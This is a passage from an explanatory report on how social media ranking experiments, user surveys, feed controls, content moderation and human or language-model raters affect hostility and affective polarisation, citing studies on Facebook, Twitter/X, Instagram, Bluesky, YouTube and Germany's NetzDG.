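Removing reshares is a blunt correction because it takes out a friend's link to a local newspaper along with a furious post about the other party. Like other experiments on individual users' feeds, the reshare experiment did not change the incentives of people who write posts.

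### Fewer posts from one's own side

People who worry about echo chambers usually want feeds to contain less from the user's own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began by measuring how much of this content feeds contained. A Facebook classifier gave every American adult user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

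The median user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

The researchers then spent three months demoting everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including non-political posts. They used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people with a nearly empty feed. The study had 23,377 participants, about half of whom kept their usual feed.

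| Source of posts | Usual feed | Feed with like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Sources on the other side filled only about two-fifths of the space this freed. Participants viewed roughly 260 posts a day, so they saw about 16 more from the other side each day. If those posts were political about as often as Facebook posts in general, only one or two a day were about politics.

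The demotion also went against people's habits. Participants were more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to react to a post from the other side. Both tendencies would normally lead an engagement-based algorithm to push the feed back towards the old mix.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of their eight main outcomes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them, and they calculated that the study could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. None of 272 subgroup tests was significant. The estimated effects also didn't vary with how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence that years of use had not made participants unresponsive.

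The researchers offer several explanations. Political posts are a small part of Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of what people read and hear about politics. Opinions are also hard to shift during a bitter election campaign. Seeing fewer like-minded posts also might not undo the effects of seeing more, and the researchers tested only a reduction, for ethical reasons.

### Paying people to follow the other side

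Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, added opposing views to people's Twitter feeds. In October 2017 they surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random group of them $11 each to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. The researchers didn't tell people beforehand what it would retweet, and paid them up to $18 more for answering weekly questions about the messages.

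Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) on a seven-point scale of opinions on issues. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The paper also reports a much larger estimated shift, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. This is weak evidence that closer reading hardened people's views more, because the method assumes that only those who complied were affected. It attributes the group's average shift to them alone, so the fewer they are, the larger the estimate for each person.

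Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the shift. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted. The result also concerns opinions on policy, not feelings about Democrats.

### Offering people the other side's news

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that news from the other political side made people slightly less hostile to that side. The experiment began in early 2018 with 37,494 American Facebook users. Some were invited to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as the New York Times and MSNBC, and others to up to four conservative ones, such as the Wall Street Journal and Fox News. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, although nobody paid them to subscribe or keep reading.

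Participants read the other side's news when it appeared in their feeds. In the two weeks after the offer, visits to opposing outlets' websites rose by 79%, from a low base of 1.7 per person.

About two months after the offer, 17,635 people completed a final survey. Those offered the other side's outlets scored 0.03 SD lower on affective polarisation than those offered their own side's. For people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimated a difference of 0.06 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties was 0.58 degrees narrower for everyone with the offer and 0.96 degrees narrower for those who subscribed because of it, though the thermometer result alone isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Opinions on issues didn't change detectably.

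Facebook's algorithm weakened the correction. People who subscribed to outlets from the other side saw substantially fewer posts from those outlets than people who subscribed to outlets from their own side did. Levy estimated that a feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees. That figure is extrapolated from a small subsample of people who had also installed a browser extension, so it is much less certain than the main result.

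### Why the two results differ

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because Bail and colleagues measured opinions on issues, while the small improvement Levy found was in feelings. Their results on issues do differ, though, since Bail and colleagues found that Republicans moved away from the views they were reading, and Levy looked for such a backlash and found no evidence of one.

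One possible reason is who was speaking. Levy suggests that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing news outlets do, and *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes the same difference between the experiments. Bail and colleagues point out that political elites are more polarised than ordinary voters. But the two kinds of source overlap, since Bail and colleagues' bots also retweeted some media organisations, and news outlets can seem partisan too, as Fox News does to most Democrats.

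Whether people choose to see opposing posts may also matter. A conservative who finds MSNBC infuriating could turn down Levy's offer, unsubscribe later or scroll past the posts. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following the bot and asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking so that the bot's messages would appear, so they may have reached people who would never have read such messages voluntarily. If so, a platform that adds opposing posts to everyone's feed should expect results closer to theirs than to Levy's.

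Neither study varied the source and participants' choice separately, but a newer result favours the source as the explanation. When Stray and colleagues inserted posts from credible news outlets of varied politics into people's feeds in 2024 and 2025, polarisation fell slightly, even though participants hadn't chosen the outlets.

Talking to opponents may also affect people differently from reading their posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes experiments in which affective polarisation rose after people interacted in like-minded groups and fell after they interacted in mixed ones. A feed can show people their opponents' posts without the two sides interacting.

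### Slowing people down

A platform can also try to improve posts before anyone sees them. In early 2021 Twitter tested a prompt for people about to send an offensive reply. When a user pressed "Reply", a classifier trained on human labels scored the draft. If the score was high enough, the app showed the draft again and let the user send, edit or delete it. Before the test, raters agreed that 95% of a sample of the replies the classifier flagged were toxic.

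*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports results for 219,052 users over six weeks. All three authors worked for Twitter at the time. The half of users who could receive the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, averaging 5.8 each instead of 6.2.

After seeing the prompt, users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37% made the reply less offensive. In 18%, the user merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and 3% made the reply worse.

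The prompt had some effect beyond the flagged reply. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer people went on to write at least five offensive drafts. Other users' responses to flagged replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% in the control group). But the prompt became less effective with repetition, as people cancelled 11% of flagged replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share after that.

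The total number of replies didn't fall, which eases the concern that prompts silence people. But it also means the prompt would do little to change a ranking that counts rude and polite replies equally.

Twitter had tried a similar approach in 2020, showing a prompt to people about to retweet an article they hadn't opened. By Twitter's own figures, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it (TechRadar, *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*). Some then decided not to retweet.

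More recently, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) tried to change the mood of a whole platform. In their experiment, *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, 2,282 American adults discussed energy and climate for 15 minutes on an app the team had built. The other users were AI bots, though participants thought they were people. One group got instructions to ask questions and "spark curiosity". Another got the same instructions, plus a box with the prompt "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button in place of "Like".

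Over a quarter of an hour, participants who got these cues asked more questions, and their posts were less toxic. They liked and commented less, but didn't report enjoying the app significantly less. Their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, didn't change detectably.

These tests of prompts and cues show that small obstacles can change what people write and share. None of them measured affective polarisation, so any effect on how people feel about the other party is unknown.

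### Why tone seems to matter more than balance

The political side a post comes from is a poor predictor of its effect on readers. A post from an opponent might be a holiday photograph, a news report or an insult, and a post from an ally might be an attack on the other party. Changing how many posts people see from each side changes the amount of all of these at once. Piccardi and colleagues therefore describe experiments on exposure to the other side as "more diffuse in their impact" than their own, which singled out hostile posts.

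Nyhan and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or about one fewer a day. Piccardi and colleagues demoted an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day, and people's feelings towards the other party became warmer. In a parallel test, they added about 11 hostile posts a day, and feelings towards the other party cooled by about 2.5 degrees, even though the added posts matched the reader's own politics.

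The comparison is limited partly because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, and on average about a third of what their participants saw was political. Changing the tone of political posts could do less on Facebook, where far fewer posts are political. Levy's result also suggests that seeing more ordinary news from the other side can help a little. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would show people the same number of posts from opponents and vary only how hostile those posts were.

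## Ranking by what users say they want

A platform can ask readers what they want to see instead of deciding for them which posts are too hostile. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, a feed built from people's answers contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But each participant had to rate about twenty posts, and few people would do that every time they open an app. Platforms can instead survey a few users and use a model to predict everyone else's answers, or they can give everyone controls and hope that people use them.

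### From an answer to a score

A survey-based system asks a small random sample of users a question, such as whether the post they have just seen was worth their time. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from what the platform already knows about the user and the post. The model can then estimate how any user would answer about any post, and the feed algorithm adds this estimate to the engagement score:

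score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability) + survey weight × predicted probability of a favourable answer

Under X's August 2026 weights, the friendly post from the earlier example scored 0.085 and the hostile one 0.18. Suppose a survey model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the friendly post worth their time, and a 30% chance for the hostile one. These probabilities and the survey weights below are invented.

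| Survey weight | Friendly post | Hostile post | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.180 | Hostile |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.240 | Hostile |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.270 | Friendly |

The friendly post ranks above the hostile one once the survey weight reaches about 0.24. If the user enjoys political fights and has a 60% chance of approving of the hostile post, the weight has to exceed 0.95. So a survey corrects the ranking only where people's answers differ from their reactions, and company staff still decide how much the answers count.

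Facebook uses such a system for Reels, its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), randomly chosen users rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings from the main ranking model's predictions. The system then gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

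Users agreed that only 48.3% of the videos picked by Meta's earlier rules of thumb matched their interests. The survey model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. None of these figures measures polarisation. Someone fascinated by videos attacking the other party can truthfully answer that those videos match their interests.

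### Few answers, and not from everyone

Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses them to steer a model that learns mostly from users' behaviour.

People who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and half of them like it. If 4% of those who like it and 1% of the rest respond, the platform gets 20 favourable answers and 5 unfavourable ones. The post then appears to have 80% approval when the true figure is 50%.

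Meta gives some survey answers more weight than others to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't. This works when the platform can observe those differences, such as age or how often people use the app. It can't fully correct for a difference in opinion that the platform can't detect from its other data. If people who are tired of political fights also ignore surveys about those fights, the model will underestimate how many people feel that way.

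The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) nevertheless considers it reasonable to apply some users' answers to the rest, since the answers are at least explicit. It also suggests that small groups of users could deliberate at length about what the algorithm should aim for, and that the platform could apply their conclusions to everyone. This would make the answers less hasty, but who is in the group would matter more.

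### The choice of question

Much of what outsiders know about platforms' use of surveys comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper combines what industry staff and academics said at a day-long workshop with public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents.

Several participants had found that small changes in a question's wording change the answers. For example, asking "Does this post make you angry?" gets a different result from asking whether it would make people angry. Many users also rate almost everything 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves the model little to learn from. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

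Staff can also bring in their own judgement through their choice of question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Such a survey still records what users think, but the company chose the question partly for the answers it expected.

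In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. This shows that using predicted survey answers can change which political posts people see, though less misinformation does not necessarily mean less hostility.

### Whether surveys keep people coming back

Companies are more likely to adopt a correction that doesn't drive users away. They distinguish short-term engagement from retention, which is whether people still use the platform weeks or months later. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more than people with chronological ones, as Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement*. Workshop participants concluded that platforms could raise retention further by adding other signals, including surveys.

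The evidence on whether survey models correlate with long-term retention was mostly private, and in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, but other models did not. The result depended on the survey's wording, the period, and whether the platform counted views or visits.

Meta reports that its Reels model improved retention, but doesn't say by how much or for how long. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a survey-based prediction to the last stage of a social media platform's ranking, and engagement, retention and content quality all improved. Their experiment lasted 14 days, so it can't show what happens over months. These results still make it hard to argue that asking users what they want must be bad for business. However, the Knight-Georgetown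 Institute found that the use of surveys in recommendation was "far from pervasive".

### Controls that few people use

Controls let users say what they want at any time, whereas surveys depend on the platform asking. Instagram added several controls in 2026, and in June it extended one called "Your Algorithm" to its main feed. Users can add or remove the topics that influence their recommendations (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*), but they can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Topic controls are also poorly suited to reducing hostility, because a calm post about an election and an abusive one can have the same topic.

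In December Instagram went further and let American teenagers, but no other users, opt out of its algorithm altogether. The option results from a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general (Bell, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, 2026). X already offered everyone a chronological feed and a "not interested" button. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one, because there are many better ways to rank.

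Most people do not use ranking controls, whatever options platforms offer. At the workshop, most platforms said that at most a few per cent of people use them. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed.

Defaults strongly affect which settings people use. An internal Meta document from 2021 describes a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of users turned it on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was the default. To make feeds calmer, a platform could likewise demote hostile posts by default and let users opt out. But some of the 35% may have left the setting on without actively wanting it. A strong default largely replaces the user's judgement with the platform's, unless the company bases the default on what users say in surveys.

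Another reply is that a model trained on a small number of clicks can predict what users in general dislike. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The company nevertheless used signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. According to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, this cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%. Users' ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a correction based on users' own feedback can reduce inflammatory posts.

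Partisans have a reason to click strategically once their clicks affect other people's feeds. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much any one person's clicks count, or give users trust scores that help identify coordinated groups.

### Sliders for values

Ziv Epstein's study of X found that its ranking favoured posts that conflict with users' stated values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried letting users set those values themselves. They used a list of 19 from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, equality, wealth and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Users give every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program ranks posts by:

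score = sum over all 19 values of (user's weight × strength in the post)

If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −1, a post that rates 6 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4. On 4,562 posts that people had labelled, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several did so 62% of the time. For people who could use all 19 sliders,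 the new order had almost nothing in common with X's.

People may recognise a feed without preferring it. Nobody used the sliders for more than one session, and the researchers say it would take a longer study to establish whether people choose such feeds over engagement-based ones. The researchers didn't measure affective polarisation.

The formula also gives users no way to turn down hostility, which isn't one of the 19 values. The nearest is "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming people, but a post that contradicts a value gets the same 0 as an unrelated post. An insult and a picture of a sunset would both score 0 for respect. A furious post accusing the other party of betraying justice could rate 5 for equality and go to the top of the feed for a user who cares about equality. Respect was also the value people found hardest to recognise. They picked the right feed in 47%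 of cases, though there were only 17 people.

### Feeds made by other people

Someone who doesn't want to adjust 19 sliders could let another person build the feed. Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines 88,302 of the resulting feeds and draws on interviews with 24 people who make feeds and two who develop tools for making them.

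Competing feeds could offer rankings that a single company won't. A civil rights group or a news organisation could offer its own, and users could pick the one they trust. But most Bluesky feeds are small and simple. The median feed had an estimated three subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The researchers estimated these numbers from likes because Bluesky doesn't publish them. Nearly all the feed creators they interviewed selected posts by keyword, so a typical feed gathers posts about a topic such as gardening or a video game and doesn't assess their tone.

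Money and data help explain this. Most creators are unpaid hobbyists, and some pay for their tools or servers. The creator of one of the largest news feeds estimated that it earned $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, and gave about half of that away. Bluesky's own recommendation feed can also use data on clicks and views, which outside developers have mostly lacked, although the company has begun to share some of it.

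Users don't necessarily choose feeds that avoid engagement ranking, either. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. A choice of feeds lets people leave an algorithm they dislike, but it does little for people who like an algorithm that makes them angry. It also does little for new users, who often don't know that custom feeds exist, according to several creators.

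### A feed without opponents

The most serious objection to ranking by stated preferences is that people may ask for a feed with no political opponents in it. The feed in Milli and colleagues' simulation already leaned that way. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see a similar risk in their sliders, because users could mute values they don't share. Someone who turns tradition down to −1 will probably see fewer posts from conservatives, including polite ones.

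People may answer differently when asked about a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to each arrange 15 Facebook posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with one ranked by the posts' original engagement.

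The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources higher and contained a similar mix of left and right. One participant deliberately placed Fox News next to CNN. Another hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up anger between the parties. Users can't easily express such judgements if they are asked only whether they want more posts like the one they are seeing.

The result is encouraging but weak. Participants were choosing for someone else, and people may pick a balanced feed for others that they wouldn't want themselves. The researchers had also built the set of posts to be politically mixed, and left out four people whose reactions to posts matched their stated wishes. Two participants who wanted a trustworthy feed didn't know the news sources, and ended up with a feed close to the engagement-based one.

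A platform can also keep individual answers but use them differently. Milli and colleagues removed the tilt towards the reader's own side by breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility. But a model that predicts probabilities produces hardly any exact ties, so engineers would have to create them, for instance by rounding. If an ally's insult has a 64% chance of a favourable answer and an opponent's civil post has a 61% chance, rounding to the nearest 10% puts both at 60%, and the civil post ranks first. An insult with a 90% chance would still rank above it. The coarser the rounding, the more often civil posts will rank above hostile ones that users are more likely to say they want.

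Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead suggest that platforms let users raise or lower a value only within the range found in most people's feeds, so that nobody could filter it out completely. Either remedy would overrule some of what users ask for, which is awkward for an approach whose appeal is that users decide.

### Satisfaction and polarisation

Researchers have mostly tested these tools for whether people like or recognise the result, not for whether it makes them less hostile.

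| Tool | What researchers measured | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated feed built from users' answers (Milli and colleagues) | Content, and reactions to each post | No significant difference from Twitter's feed |
| Survey model for Reels (Meta) | Ratings, engagement, retention | Not reported |
| Facebook's model of dislike (Cunningham and colleagues) | Ratings, inflammatory content | Not reported |
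| Value sliders (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues) | Whether people recognised their feed | Not measured |
| Feeds curated for an imaginary user (Kim and colleagues) | Source quality, political mix, satisfaction | Not measured |

The one result on feelings covers only people's immediate reactions to posts. The eight-week Bluesky experiment did measure animosity, but the researchers assigned its custom feeds, and none of the feeds ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

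Better ratings for individual posts don't even guarantee that people will be happier with the platform. When Facebook began ranking by meaningful social interactions in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes often alter what people report seeing, but typically move broad attitudes, including polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform advised the workshop that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is easier to reduce a particular bad experience than to improve well-being in general.

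An experiment with a single survey at the end would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The larger slider experiment had 250 people in six groups.

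## Paid reviewers and raters

Platforms also pay people to judge posts. Reviewers rule on individual posts, usually ones somebody has reported, while raters label examples used to train classifiers.

Raters can do more about polarisation than reviewers can. If a post calls the other party's voters idiots but breaks no rule, a reviewer has to leave it up. A classifier trained on raters' labels can still recognise the post as hostile, so the feed algorithm can demote it.

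### How a reviewer handles a post

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, set unusually strict terms for this work. From January 2018, large platforms risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's report. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, describe how platforms typically handled a report:

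1. A user reports a post through a special button.
2. The platform checks the post against its own rules. If the post breaks them, the platform may delete it worldwide.
3. If not, the platform checks the post against the parts of the German criminal code that the law lists. If the post is unlawful, the platform blocks it in Germany.
4. A post that passes both checks stays up.

Platforms also use software to find posts for review. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), written for the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, describes how the company trains its reviewers and software. YouTube first gives new rules to a small team of experienced reviewers. If they apply the rules accurately, YouTube tests the rules with reviewers who have other backgrounds and languages, and may reword the rules. The reviewers' decisions then train software to find similar videos. The software removes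 some videos automatically when its confidence is high and sends others to reviewers, whose decisions train it further. YouTube's reviewers therefore also do some of the work of raters.

Many reports concern posts that break no rule. Around recent elections in Ireland and Moldova, organisations that had signed the EU code sent YouTube 173 urgent reports, and YouTube found no violation in 110 of them. Context can also excuse a video that would otherwise break the rules. In a risk assessment for the European Commission, YouTube's owner Google (2025) gives the example of insults aimed at children that appear in an anti-bullying campaign.

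### More posts than people can read

YouTube has over 400 million monthly users in the EU alone and is available in more than 80 languages. Google calls automated systems its "primary tool" for enforcing YouTube's rules. According to the company's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube's models were already helping to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day in December 2019. Watching even 200,000 hours a day, with one viewer per video, would take 25,000 people working eight hours each.

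Text is quicker to judge, but there is more of it. The raters hired for *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) labelled roughly 30 to 60 comments an hour. X users in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day. At 60 posts an hour, rating one person's daily feed would take more than two and a half hours, so a full-time rater could keep up with about three users. Many users see the same posts, which would reduce the work, but the ratings would have to be ready within seconds of someone opening the app. Reviewers therefore see only the small share of posts that users or software have picked out.

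### What stricter removal did in Germany

Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested whether the German law made Twitter less hateful. They collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee", and scored them for toxicity with Perspective, the Google classifier that Brady and colleagues used on Bluesky. They compared everyone else with the users whose tweets had been among the most toxic before the law. The toxicity of the latter group's tweets fell by 19% of the average score, relative to everyone else's. In a separate comparison, tweets by followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) became about 5% less toxic relative to other users'.

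The 5% figure for AfD followers is probably the safer guide, because the researchers chose them by party. People chosen because they had recently posted very toxic tweets would tend to calm down a little anyway. Both figures cover only tweets still online when the researchers collected them, so they reflect the removal of hateful tweets as well as any change in what people wrote.

Even the larger drop is modest, at 0.073 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. The researchers illustrate it with two sentences. One demands that "refugee scum" be removed from Germany and scores 0.92. The other leaves out the insult but still says that these refugees should get out of Germany, and it scores 0.84.

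The law also seems to have reduced violence. Attacks on refugees fell more in places where more people followed the AfD on Facebook, by 1% for each standard deviation of followers per head. The researchers also compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that removing posts made group attacks harder to organise.

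Attitudes did not seem to improve along with behaviour. A large German survey asked the same people in 2016 and 2018 whether refugees were good for the economy, the culture and their own area. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no evidence that active social media users became more positive compared with non-users, even among AfD supporters. The study didn't measure affective polarisation, because the questions were about refugees rather than supporters of rival parties.

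Critics feared that the threat of fines would lead platforms to remove too much. The study *Germany's NetzDG* found that the law had not provoked mass requests for removals. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that people had stopped discussing controversial political issues, and estimated that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%. But two of those researchers, Müller and Schwarz, still warn that removing posts may distort online speech, and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead (*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, 2025).

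Banning an account can have a similar effect on tone. Müller and Schwarz found in an earlier study that after Twitter removed Donald Trump's account in January 2021, his followers' tweets became less toxic compared with those of other users. His followers also engaged less with the platform.

None of these studies shows that human review reduces affective polarisation. They measured hostile speech, violence, platform use and attitudes to refugees. In the German study, online hostility and violence fell but people's attitudes didn't detectably change, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people's feelings improve when their behaviour does.

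### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube has used raters to demote videos that its reviewers couldn't remove under its rules. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking those rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube said that people could still find them through search and that a channel's subscribers could still get them as recommendations.

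The company asked outside evaluators to judge a sample of videos using public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and doctors judged videos about medical treatments. The company then trained models on the evaluators' consensus to find similar videos on the rest of the site. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the evaluators assessed, among other things, whether a video promoted unsubstantiated conspiracy theories. Gizmodo objected that the public didn't know who the evaluators were.

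By the autumn, Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when YouTube recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is YouTube's own before-and-after figure, and the company had made more than 30 changes to its recommendations by then, so outsiders can't tell how much the raters contributed. The videos also accounted for less than 1% of American viewing, so the average person's recommendations can't have changed much.

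The result also provides little evidence about polarisation. YouTube reported how long people watched but not how they felt, and the project was aimed largely at misinformation. A video that mocked the other party's voters without making a false claim might not have counted as borderline.

By March 2021 YouTube had extended the changes to every country where it operates. In its March 2026 report, YouTube still lists limiting the spread of harmful misinformation among its methods, and says that human evaluators help train its detection systems. That passage is repeated from the previous report and concerns material that breaks the rules, so it doesn't confirm that evaluators still score borderline videos as they did in 2019.

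### Turning "constructive" into a label

Raters need workable definitions of "constructive" and "divisive" before they can label posts that way. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, some of whom worked for Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops tools for online discussion, tried to define labels for the qualities that Jigsaw's "bridging" classifiers are meant to detect. Curiosity, for example, means trying to clarify something or asking questions to understand a person or topic better. Alienation means describing opponents as less human, inferior or outside society's norms.

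In two pilot studies, each with 40 online workers, the researchers showed how much the wording matters. An average of five people judged each post. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a score that allows for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 comments and each finds alienation in five, but only three of those comments are the same. They disagree about four comments, when chance alone would produce about 9.5 disagreements. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/9.5, or about 0.58, although they agree on 96 of the 100 comments. Simple percentages can make raters look very reliable when the quality they are looking for is rare.

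In the first pilot, the scores for different qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, the scores in the second pilot ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

For the main project, the researchers hired two small groups of raters through a staffing agency. The raters worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour. Each group attended three training sessions, where raters labelled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements. The researchers used these discussions to improve the definitions, which they finalised before the real work began. The raters continued to discuss difficult cases in weekly meetings.

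In all, the raters labelled 11,973 reader comments posted on news sites through Civil Comments, a service that closed in 2017. The researchers first used a model to find comments likely to show the qualities they wanted, because these were rare. The table compares agreement among the raters with agreement in an earlier project of similar size, where people worked alone from written instructions.

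| Quality | Raters working alone: alpha | Raters who met weekly: alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Compassion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Respect | no comparison | 0.49 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Agreement rose for every quality the researchers could compare, most for curiosity. But the raters still disagreed a good deal. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people or comments to the two methods, so the meetings may not explain the whole improvement. People who meet every week may also adopt one another's habits. As Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out, alpha measures how well a rater matches the others, not whether the label is right.

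Jigsaw added classifiers for bridging qualities to Perspective, and Stray and colleagues used them in two of their five alternative feeds. Jigsaw will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers won't be able to score new posts with it, so studies that relied on it will be harder to repeat.

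### Language models as raters

Jigsaw gives advances in AI as one reason for closing Perspective. A language model can apply written instructions without thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Researchers still need human labels to check whether it applies them correctly.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) ran such a check on 405 political Facebook posts. Two of the researchers rated each post from 1 to 3 on eight qualities taken from political science, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. For animosity, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both. The eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24.

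The two researchers reached an alpha of 0.895, far above the scores in *Annotator in the Loop*. They had written the rules themselves, and the rules were close to a checklist, which makes the high score less surprising.

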